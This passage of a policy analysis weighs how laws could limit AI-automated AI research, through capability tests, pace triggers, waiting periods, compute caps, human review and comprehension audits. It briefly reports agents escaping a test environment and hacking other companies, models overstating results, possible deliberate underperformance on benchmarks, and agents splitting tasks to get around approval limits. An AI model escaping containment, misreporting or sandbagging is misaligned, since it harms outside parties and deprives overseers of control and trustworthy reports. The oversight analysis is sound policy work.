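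The wording of the options was a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%. An employee who thought there was a 45% chance of the model replacing a junior researcher within three months would have ticked the same box as one who thought it impossible. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage. The survey's title also included the capability level it was meant to rule out, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards low answers. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because of its own experiments on software developers.

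METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It based this on its own evaluations and on the fact that the public had been using the model without reports of it automating any key field. Months of use thus provided some of the most convincing evidence, which a regulator deciding whether to let Anthropic start using the model would not have had. This weakens the main attraction of capability-based rules, which is that a system can be tested before it is used.

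Asking about an entry-level job makes sense as a cautious stand-in for Anthropic's real threshold, because a system that cannot replace the most junior researcher cannot replace all researchers. But once employees start answering yes, their answers don't show how far the system is from that threshold. Employees may start answering yes soon. By August, according to thezvi, substantial numbers of engineers were starting to say that AI could fully replace junior employees within several months.

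### Testing for replacement more directly

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a newer test called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Claude Mythos Preview solved reliably, so the test should take longer to saturate. As thezvi reports, Anthropic thinks a model that scores about 85% could fully substitute for its research staff.

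| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 (internal only) | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's estimate for full substitution | about 85% |

This test addresses the legal question more directly than a staff survey does, and a regulator could repeat it. But finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job. Researchers also have to notice problems worth solving, and the link between scoring 85% on this test and being able to do the rest of the job is Anthropic's judgement.

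The choice of test also affects how far apart models seem. Model 2 is 12.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on CoBench, but it was only 1.5 points ahead of the earlier models on Anthropic's index of general capability, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. He guesses that Anthropic did not bother to give an internal research model a wide range of general skills. If so, a law that used a general index would underestimate the kind of model it was most concerned with.

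Epoch AI tried to test invention instead of diagnosis. In its experiment, published in October 2026 as *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, AI models had to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The models had not seen the human method, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. The method from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and the one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

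This experiment suggests that neither model was close to replacing a good researcher, but it tested only one discovery, and a different one might have suited the models better. The test also becomes less informative once models know about the discovery. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it. A regulator that wanted to use such a test every few months would need a steady supply of recent discoveries that no model had learned about, and developers would have to keep those discoveries secret until the test was over.

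Anthropic's later judgements are consistent with this. The company described Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places that model "well below" them, and METR's outside testing was consistent with that judgement.

### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

A system judged unable to do AI research may still have many of the relevant abilities. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted one set of research problems and scored slightly above the threshold on another. It solved an average of 21 of the 45 hardest problems in a standard software test, but Anthropic's staff said it could not run a vaguely defined week-long project. Whether it "can do AI research" depends on which of these abilities a court considers.

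AI could become dangerous before it meets Anthropic's replacement test. METR objects that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results, while people still decide the overall direction. Such systems would fail the test because they could not replace the whole research staff, yet they could speed up research enormously. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic says that AI has already made its research significantly faster, though it does not believe that the work is moving twice as fast.

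A model's ability also depends on the software around it. Scaffolding that lets a model check its work, or start copies of itself to work in parallel, can make it succeed where it would otherwise fail, and so can more time. One of OpenAI's tests gives an agent five hours to improve a small model, while the full version of the test allows ten. To define a capability, a statute therefore has to specify the scaffold, the time and the budget. Even then, an old model could cross the line if somebody wrote better software for it, with no new training run for a regulator to notice.

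Anthropic's survey dealt with this by asking about the next three months instead of the present. A law could do the same, and require developers to test a model with the best scaffold they have and repeat the test whenever they make a substantial change to it. The law would still require a forecast, and two honest developers could disagree.

### Early warnings and graded levels

People who favour capability-based rules can reply that the law does not need to find the exact point where a tool becomes a researcher. It only needs to act somewhat before it. The trigger could be

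*L* = *D* − (*g* + *e*),

where *D* is the score at which the danger begins, *g* is the most that scores might rise before the next test, and *e* is the likely error in the measurement. Take 85% on CoBench as the danger point. If scores could rise by 12.5 points between tests, which is the gap between Mythos 5 and Model 2, and the error is 5 points, the trigger should be 67.5%. Model 2 would be just under it. If the error is 10 points, the trigger falls to 62.5% and Model 2 is over it.

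With a margin, people will still argue about where to draw the line, but the argument will be about how fast scores rise between tests, which a regulator can find out. A wide margin is also much easier to defend if crossing the trigger leads to more testing than if it leads to a ban.

That is the reason for having several levels. Anthropic itself writes that it may make sense to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards attached. A statute might have four:

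| What the system can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Improve training code as well as a skilled engineer | Notify the regulator and retest every three months |
| Replace an entry-level researcher | Allow outside testing and protect the model against theft |
| Carry out nearly all research while people choose the direction | Get approval before internal use |
| Replace the entire research staff | Stop using the system for AI research unless licensed |

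Under this scheme, METR's example of a system that does everything except choose the research direction would need approval. A rule that applied only at full replacement would not cover it. As with stepped limits on AI's share of the work, a mistake about the level would do little harm except at the last step, where it could halt a developer's research or let a dangerous system run.

Levels help only if the tests can distinguish them. If all four depended on the same benchmark, a saturated score would put a model at the top level or leave the regulator unable to place it. The regulator could better separate the levels by using cheap automatic tests for the lower ones and giving models and experienced researchers the same unpublished problems for the upper ones. It would need new problems each time. It would also need a rule for inconclusive results, since Anthropic's tests in February could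 neither show that Claude Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher nor rule it out. The statute could treat such a model as having reached the level until its developer shows otherwise. This seems reasonable for the lower levels, because a developer whose model is wrongly placed there would have to do little more than some additional testing and security work.

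## Rules based on how fast AI progresses

A pace-based rule might require an outside audit once a developer's AI systems improve at twice their usual speed, or it might forbid the developer to let them improve that fast. The audit rule makes that speed a trigger, which a company may exceed if it accepts the consequences, while the prohibition makes it a limit.

### The case for regulating speed

A safety team may need months to understand a new model, and a legislature may need years to pass a statute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He points out that in only four years, AI models went from struggling to write one sensible line of code to writing most of the leading developers' code. OpenAI similarly worries that if AI research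 speeds up enough, new risks could appear faster than the company's current oversight practices can find and fix them.

A rule based on the speed of AI progress addresses this directly, whatever mix of people and machines does the research. A developer could not avoid it by hiring extra staff, and courts would not have to decide whether a system "could replace" a researcher. The rule would also cover METR's example of AI that speeds up everything except the choice of research direction.

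Slowing AI progress helps only if someone can use the extra time. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in sophisticated ways. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are informative enough that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

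People outside the companies also need time. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers may have to pace AI so that society can "harden around some of these new capability levels", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

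### Anthropic's doubling test

Besides the staff-replacement test, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a trigger based on pace. For it to apply, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling of the normal rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automated research must plausibly explain a substantial part of that doubling. Gains from more staff, more computing or a general rise in productivity would not count towards that part. The trend must also look likely to cause further acceleration if it continues.

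The "normal rate" is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations, whichever is higher.

Anthropic illustrates doubling with some arithmetic. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing as the year before, and that better algorithms make each unit of computing 3 times as useful. "Effective" computing then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, so the factor is 9 × 9 = 81, and not 18. More generally, if a normal year multiplies effective computing by *G*, a year at *a* times the normal pace multiplies it by

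*G*ᵃ.

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the pace of AI progress, and the same numbers help explain why. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement, algorithms would improve 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold. But computing would still grow only 3-fold, because AI that writes code does not speed up the building of chip factories. Total progress would be 27-fold, equal to a year and a half at the normal pace. To reach 81-fold, or two years of normal progress, with the usual growth in computing, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three times the normal pace.

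Doubling researchers' output may not double the pace of algorithmic improvement, because experiments have to wait for chips. Anthropic's engineers now produce about eight times as much code each quarter as they did a few years earlier, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, but nobody has suggested that the company's models improve eight times as fast.

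The figure of 3 for algorithms is only an example, but it is not far from published estimates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts algorithmic progress at a factor of about 3.5 per year.

A developer that crosses Anthropic's line can continue development, but the company recommends that it then make a strong argument for safety, covering theft by well-resourced states, misuse by insiders and the possibility that the model has dangerous goals. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard itself if its competitors don't.

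### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI sets a much higher bar with a much harsher consequence. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it either is a superhuman research scientist or causes a "generational" improvement, such as the step from the model o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The speed-up must last for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

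OpenAI's example of the faster pace is a generation every four weeks, which implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. The amount of progress made before this trigger takes effect is the speed-up multiplied by the time it must last. If "several months" means six, then at a fivefold speed-up OpenAI could make 30 months of progress at its 2024 pace, or between six and seven generations, while waiting to see whether the speed-up lasted. If "several" means three, the figure is 15 months.

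Even this assumes that the pace jumps overnight to five times normal. If it climbed steadily over the preceding year instead, that year would add another three years' worth of progress, and AI would have advanced by five and a half years in the 18 months before the trigger took effect.

Critics of the threshold make this complaint and add that nobody could measure whether OpenAI had crossed it. OpenAI does not define a generation or say how to tell when two improvements are equivalent. Even the best-studied trend, the time it takes better algorithms to halve the computing needed for a given result, is uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for it runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The critics also object that OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without similar protection, though OpenAI would have to acknowledge this publicly and remain more protective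 than the competitor.

Their alternative is to halt when AI can complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person two months, which is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. An independent body would measure this. The rule would probably be easier to enforce, but it is based on capability, so it avoids the difficulty of measuring pace rather than solving it.

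### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that the pace of progress had not yet doubled. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its models were starting to outpace its best internal benchmarks.

The unredacted version was less reassuring. It put the central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR, which had access to the full report, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

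METR then published its own assessment in November. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

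The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

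In Anthropic's illustrative arithmetic, effective computing would grow 65-fold in a year at a pace of 1.9 and only 22-fold at a pace of 1.4, compared with 81-fold at the trigger. If a statute had set the trigger at exactly 2, lawyers for either side could have used this report to support their case. A legislature could avoid that dispute by specifying what happens when the confidence interval includes the threshold. For example, the duty might apply unless the developer can show that its pace is below 2. That would be a reasonable rule if the duty were to undergo an audit, but a harsh one if the developer had to halt its work.

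The condition about causes looks easier to meet. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

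### From triggers to limits

On July 28, 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they want the tools to exist in case a slowdown becomes necessary. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

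The statement does not specify what a limit would look like. IFP, a think tank, suggests an if-then rule based on careful analysis of which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, with a threshold for each. Developers who passed a threshold would have incentives to move computing and staff from that research to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

Bodkin and colleagues list the capability checkpoints in Amodei's September plan among recent proposals for pacing. Amodei says pacing means making sure that companies take enough time to safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm that they have, not halting technical progress. A law could put this into practice by setting a series of capability levels and requiring developers to pass a safety review at each one before training anything stronger.

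Checkpoints would limit speed even if nobody measured it. If they are a distance *d* apart and each review takes a time *c*, then average progress cannot exceed

*d* / *c*,

however fast the research in between. With checkpoints one year of normal progress apart and reviews lasting six months, AI could advance at no more than twice the normal pace. With three-month reviews, the maximum would be four times. But the limit only holds if developers really stop improving their models during a review, and regulators would face constant pressure to shorten it.

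The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest in the US Congress to setting an explicit speed limit. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI kept improving at the doubled pace METR estimates for Anthropic, the 18 months before the limits were available would bring as much progress as three years at the earlier pace.

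### Waiting periods

A simpler way to slow the feedback loop is to delay using each new model to build the next one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by Eli Lifland and three colleagues (August 2026), proposes that developers use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months have passed since it finished training. The public would then usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it, which reverses the present order. The delay would also postpone the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or pass their own goals on to a successor.

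Amodei favours a shorter wait. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, lists five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for now, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and says it used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues.

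The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast AI is already progressing. The table uses the two speeds in OpenAI's definition, one generation every 20 weeks and one every four weeks.

| Waiting period | Generations behind at the 2024 pace | Generations behind at five times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's current practice) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's recommendation) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.1 to 3.2 |
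| Nine months (AI Futures Project) | 2 | 10 |

A nine-month wait would have been a moderate inconvenience in 2024 but would be a severe restriction during an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will take off have little reason to oppose a rule that would hardly affect them if they are right.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait wholly inadequate. He makes the optimistic assumption that six more generations will follow after self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with four and a half years for six nine-month waits. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, since people would keep working with older models. Anthropic describes its wait as a first small step and an experiment, and may lengthen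 it.

A waiting period has a major practical advantage because the regulator only has to check a date instead of measuring how fast AI is progressing. The regulator still has to decide what counts as using a model for AI research, and auditors would have to classify the model's activity. The AI Futures Project suggests exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but only if they do not make the rule too complicated or easy to game.

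Deciding a model's date could also be difficult. A developer might train a nine-month-old model a little further and claim that it is still the same model. But if any further training resets the date, a minor security fix would reset it too.

### Caps on computing

The same proposal would also limit how developers use their computing power. They would have to use at least 70% of it to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

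Much research improves both safety and capability, and a regulator would struggle to separate the two. Requiring companies to publish their safety research is meant to solve this problem. They would have little reason to pass off capability research as safety research, because they would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But they might also keep their most advanced methods out of the safety experiments, making the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a 5% minimum and allow some redactions.

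A developer could also get around the 70% minimum through an outside firm that rents the chips as a customer, uses the developer's models to generate training data and sells the data back to the developer. So the proposal would also ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

A fixed percentage allows more computing as a company grows. If the company with 100,000 chips triples its computing every year, its 5% allowance rises to 15,000 chips after one year and 45,000 after two. The regulator would have to lower the percentage or set an absolute cap. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers caps that rise at a rate the authorities can adjust, because a complete stop too early would freeze AI at a stage when safety work achieves relatively little.

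The AI Futures Project estimates that if American developers halted, Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up, partly because they rely on copying American models and methods. A limit in the United States alone might therefore provide a year of extra time at most, while an international agreement could provide much more.

The proposal treats pace as an imperfect target. A constant cap gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak. According to the proposal, it would be better to gain that time later, when the danger is greater and AI could do more of the safety research. If the assessors could be trusted, the proposal would favor limiting risk itself, for instance to a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. But those assessments would be subjective, and a hostile government could abuse them to punish a company it disliked. A cap on computing that applies equally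 to everyone is harder to misuse.

### The difficulty of measuring speed

Caps and waiting periods avoid most of the measurement problems, but a pace-based trigger cannot. To calculate a speed, a regulator needs at least two scores and the time between them. Suppose a capability index normally rises 12 points a year and each score may be off by 1.5 points. Over three months, normal progress is 3 points and doubled progress is 6, but the two errors together could reach 3 points, so normal progress could look doubled, or the reverse. Over a full year, the gains are 12 and 24 points, too far apart for errors of that size to confuse, but by then doubled progress would have produced two years' worth of normal gains.

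Anthropic's wording partly avoids the problem, because it lets the company act on a doubling it *expects*. A statute could do the same, or set a lower trigger, say 1.5 times, for duties such as reporting. Either approach would give earlier warning but also more false alarms.

The normal pace is uncertain because researchers have used AI tools for years, and nobody can observe how fast the field would now be moving without them. A historical baseline is a natural substitute, and Anthropic uses one, but any error in it carries over into the result. If Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 was 20% higher than its scores suggest, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. A statute could at least name the period and the index, so that everyone would be debating the same number.

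AI's contribution to a speedup is harder to measure than the speedup itself. If AI explains 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, it raised the pace of research to about 1.7 times the baseline. Under a law that counted only AI's contribution, the company would be well short of a trigger set at 2 times the baseline. But METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and AI's share is hard to isolate when AI helps existing researchers make better use of a larger supply of chips.

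The law could ignore why AI progress accelerates. If the danger is that institutions cannot keep up, they have the same problem whether the speed comes from AI, new chips or a thousand extra researchers. Such a rule would be more consistent and much easier to enforce. Anthropic asks about causes because acceleration driven by AI may feed on itself, while a hiring spree does not. A legislature that shares this concern could apply its lighter duties to any doubling and reserve a halt for one that AI plausibly caused.

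"Generation" is a poor unit because companies decide what to call their models. A developer could release ten small updates instead of one large one and never produce a generational improvement. An index avoids this problem, but different tests can give very different speeds. For instance, Model 2 was well ahead of Mythos 5 at diagnosing research problems but barely ahead on Anthropic's general index. A developer near the limit might also train its models to do badly on the index. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models on research tasks and reviewing how the company had trained them.

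A rule about speed can also wrongly restrict a company that is only following the leaders. Suppose a newcomer two years behind the leaders catches up in one year, while they advance at the normal pace. It has made three years of progress in one year, mostly by repeating what others had done, so it would break a limit that the leaders obey. Anthropic's waiting period covers only models that advance the frontier, and a statute could be limited in the same way.

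Regulators would also need much better data. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, says the US government has no reliable way to track how fast AI capabilities are accelerating inside AI companies. The bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would let federal evaluators request the companies' figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review.

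## Rules based on what humans must do

Share caps, capability thresholds and pace triggers all depend on numbers that are hard to estimate. Process-based rules avoid this by regulating how a company does its research, for example by specifying which steps a person must approve or understand.

These rules give staff specific instructions. If a colleague must read every change to the training code before it takes effect, an engineer knows exactly what to do, and an inspector can check the records afterwards. By contrast, an engineer who learns that AI did 48% of the company's research last quarter, against a limit of 50%, has little idea what to change.

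Process-based rules also protect oversight directly. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking AI's output for errors. A company could comply with a 50% cap on automation and still have no oversight of the half that AI does. Process-based rules also become more demanding as automation increases, without being amended, because people have more to approve or understand when agents produce more.

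Bodkin and colleagues point to precedents in other industries, such as regulations that certify people's knowledge in running nuclear reactors, making medicines and preparing company accounts. But engineers understand the principles of a reactor well, while nobody fully understands how a modern AI model produces its behaviour, so a rule can reasonably demand only that people understand how they built the model.

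### Approval and permission lists

The mildest of these rules requires only a person's approval. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement that no AI should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".

A statute would have to say what counts as one improvement. Agents might make hundreds of small changes to a training program overnight. If each change needs approval, someone has to be available all night to give it, but if the whole night's work counts as one improvement, one approval covers all the changes. "Assistance" is also unclear, since a person who starts the program has arguably assisted.

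A permission list is more specific. It sets out what AI agents may do without approval. Chan and colleagues count such lists among the easiest oversight measures for a company to start tracking. At the invented laboratory, agents might be free to edit ordinary code, draw charts and run experiments that cost less than $1,000. A person would have to approve larger experiments, changes to the code that trains or monitors the next model, and any request for wider permissions. Software can enforce much of this by blocking restricted actions until somebody approves them.

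The $1,000 limit is another arbitrary cutoff, and an agent could get around it by splitting a big experiment into fifty small ones, so the list would need a daily limit as well. It should also require approval for anything it doesn't mention, or agents could do whatever the drafters failed to think of.

Neither version ensures that people understand what they approve. The laboratory's agents run for 6,200 workdays a month. If they ask for permission once an hour, they make 49,600 requests a month, or about 25 per researcher per day. At five minutes per request, researchers would spend about two hours a day on approvals, and many would probably start approving requests without reading them. Laws on automated decisions have had the same problem with token human involvement.

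Some researchers say they already read little of what AI writes. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said staff have little choice but to let one copy of the model read another's output. These are anecdotes, but they come from the kind of people whose approval the law would rely on.

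### Mandatory review

A stricter rule would require a person to read the work before the company uses it. Software developers have long reviewed each other's code, and research that Bodkin and colleagues cite found that participation in these reviews predicts how many defects turn up after release. Checking early matters even more in AI research, because a flaw that gets into a trained model may be impossible to detect, and fixing it means training the model again.

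Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI to find out whether people still review code carefully. They compared pull requests from the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from the nine months to June 2026. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can comment on before merging it into the project.

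| | No detected AI, March 2024 | No detected AI, June 2026 | Detected AI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that another person reviewed | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, in reviewed changes | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Average length of a reviewed change, in lines | 370 | 600 | 770 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Bodkin and colleagues emphasise the fall in comments per line, which they take as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor almost tripled. The decline looks milder in the last two rows, which are calculated from the study's totals. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, and most of the drop in comments per line comes from changes getting longer. Reviewers also commented as often on changes where AI was detected as on the others. They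 may well be reading each line less carefully, but some of the extra length could come from automatically generated files, which the study counts as code.

The gap in review rates between the two kinds of change is not robust either, since it disappears if repositories are weighted by their number of contributors instead of their number of changes. The decline is clearer for 42 accounts that use automation tools to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only 20% in June 2026. But the rate stayed around 40% in repositories that were active throughout, and the study did not check whether these accounts used AI.

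The study could detect AI use only where it left a trace, which it did in 17% of changes by the end, so the "no detected AI" group must include some AI-written code. Volunteers and companies working in public may also behave differently from Anthropic's or OpenAI's staff working on private code. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because automatic tools may now catch errors that reviewers used to point out. The data suggest that reviewers are stretched, but they are weak evidence of how well frontier developers understand their own research.

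A common objection to mandatory review is that it would become the bottleneck. The invented laboratory's agents write 920,000 lines of merged code a month. If a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, checking it all takes 575 workdays, which is feasible for 100 researchers who already spend 900 workdays a month directing agents and checking their output. If the agents' output quadrupled, review would take 2,300 workdays, more than all the researchers work in a month.

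More generally, suppose that human review takes up a fraction *h* of a project's time and that AI makes everything else *s* times as fast. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

If human review takes 10% of a project's time and AI does the rest ten times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of only 5.3. Even infinitely fast agents could not speed it up more than tenfold. Mandatory review therefore also limits the speed of research, without anyone having to measure it. People who want to slow AI research down will welcome this.

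Companies would have a strong incentive to make review faster, most obviously by having AI read the work and summarize it for people. Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was at the third step of his scale of AI adoption and pushing towards the fourth. At the third step, automatic reviews check the work and people handle the exceptions. At the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run in a closed loop, and Claude starts most of them.

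A law could reduce the burden by requiring human review only for code that trains, tests or monitors models. If such code made up a tenth of the invented laboratory's AI-written code, review would take 58 workdays a month. But the law would then have to define that code, and companies would have a reason to move as much code as possible outside the definition.

### Examining people on their own work

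A reviewer can read code without understanding it. In randomised experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, developers who used AI to learn a new programming library were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs than those who didn't, and were not significantly faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, in which outside experts test researchers' understanding of work the researchers have already approved.

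The auditors spend months inside the company, with access to its code and plans. They select contributions, meaning pieces of research that change the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment and its conclusions. They pick some at random and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as a team's output tripling while reviewers comment less. Hundreds of agents may have worked on a contribution, but whoever directed them and accepted the result is responsible for all of it.

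They then study the contribution without telling the team. Next, they call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody on the team has time to learn what they should have known when they approved the work. If the team misses the deadline for the meeting, the contribution goes on hold until the meeting takes place.

The examination resembles a thesis defence and might last up to ninety minutes. The team explains what the work does, why it is designed that way and how it can fail. Members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or come up with answers, and they must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work. No one has to know everything, as long as somebody can answer on each important point. The standard is highest for the design, the behaviour of the code and the process the team followed. Good familiarity is enough for findings and analysis. Nobody has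 to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands.

The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing less serious gaps. A single critical gap means failure. The team then has to pause development of the contribution, and the company may not release anything that depends on it, even for internal use. The halt lasts until the auditors verify that the team has fixed the problem, even during an appeal. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. But individuals should face no punishment, because punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

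Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example, which they drafted with an AI model. A team's software runs many experiments, scores them and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the code, and colleagues reviewed every change. The team explains the design well until an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early. The team lead says the software leaves it out of the ranking, but the software actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so such a run could have ranked first. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails.

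In the other example, an engineer gets a strange test result, runs the test again and reports the second result. The engineer's reasons for ignoring the first result are poor, but the team passes the comprehension audit because the engineer knows what happened and which questions remain open. Bad research can therefore pass if the researchers understand what they did.

### How much a sample can reveal

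Audits avoid the bottleneck of mandatory review because they cover only a sample. If a fraction *f* of all contributions would fail, the probability that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

When 25% would fail, each audit has a 75% chance of finding a team that passes. The chance of this happening 17 times in a row is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.75%, so 17 audits find at least one failure with a probability of just over 99%. Rarer failures need many more audits:

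| Contributions that would fail | Audits needed for 99% detection | Chance that 17 audits find a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | 99% |
| 10% | 44 | 83% |
| 5% | 90 | 58% |
| 1% | 459 | 16% |

The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and they need 35 audits instead of 17. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. One team's contributions will tend to pass or fail together, so several audits of the same team would reveal less than the table suggests.

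Audits can find one failure and still miss most of the rest. Suppose the invented laboratory produces 500 contributions in a quarter and 125 of them would fail. Seventeen audits would catch about four of those, and the other 121 would go ahead. The main benefit would have to come from what the company does after finding a failure, and from researchers preparing for an audit that may never happen. Some evidence supports the second effect, since a 1996 experiment found that people check automated systems more carefully when they feel accountable for the outcome.

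On the other hand, a single failure does not show that a company has lost control of its research. Even if only 5% of contributions would fail an audit, which may be quite good, a company with 17 audits a quarter would have at least one failure in 97% of years. A law that treated every failure as a breach would punish almost every company. It makes more sense to halt only the affected work at first and save severe consequences for repeated failures, as Bodkin and colleagues propose.

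No company has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits, without binding halts, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting onboarding and access. That is about 0.3% of the invented laboratory's research time. Binding audits that delay a release would be a bigger burden. Qualified auditors are also scarce, because they need to know as much as the researchers they examine. Existing evaluation groups mostly depend on developers for voluntary access, and an auditor who needs the company's goodwill may hesitate to fail its most important project. A law could address this by making audits compulsory and not letting companies choose their auditors.

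### Understanding is also a matter of degree

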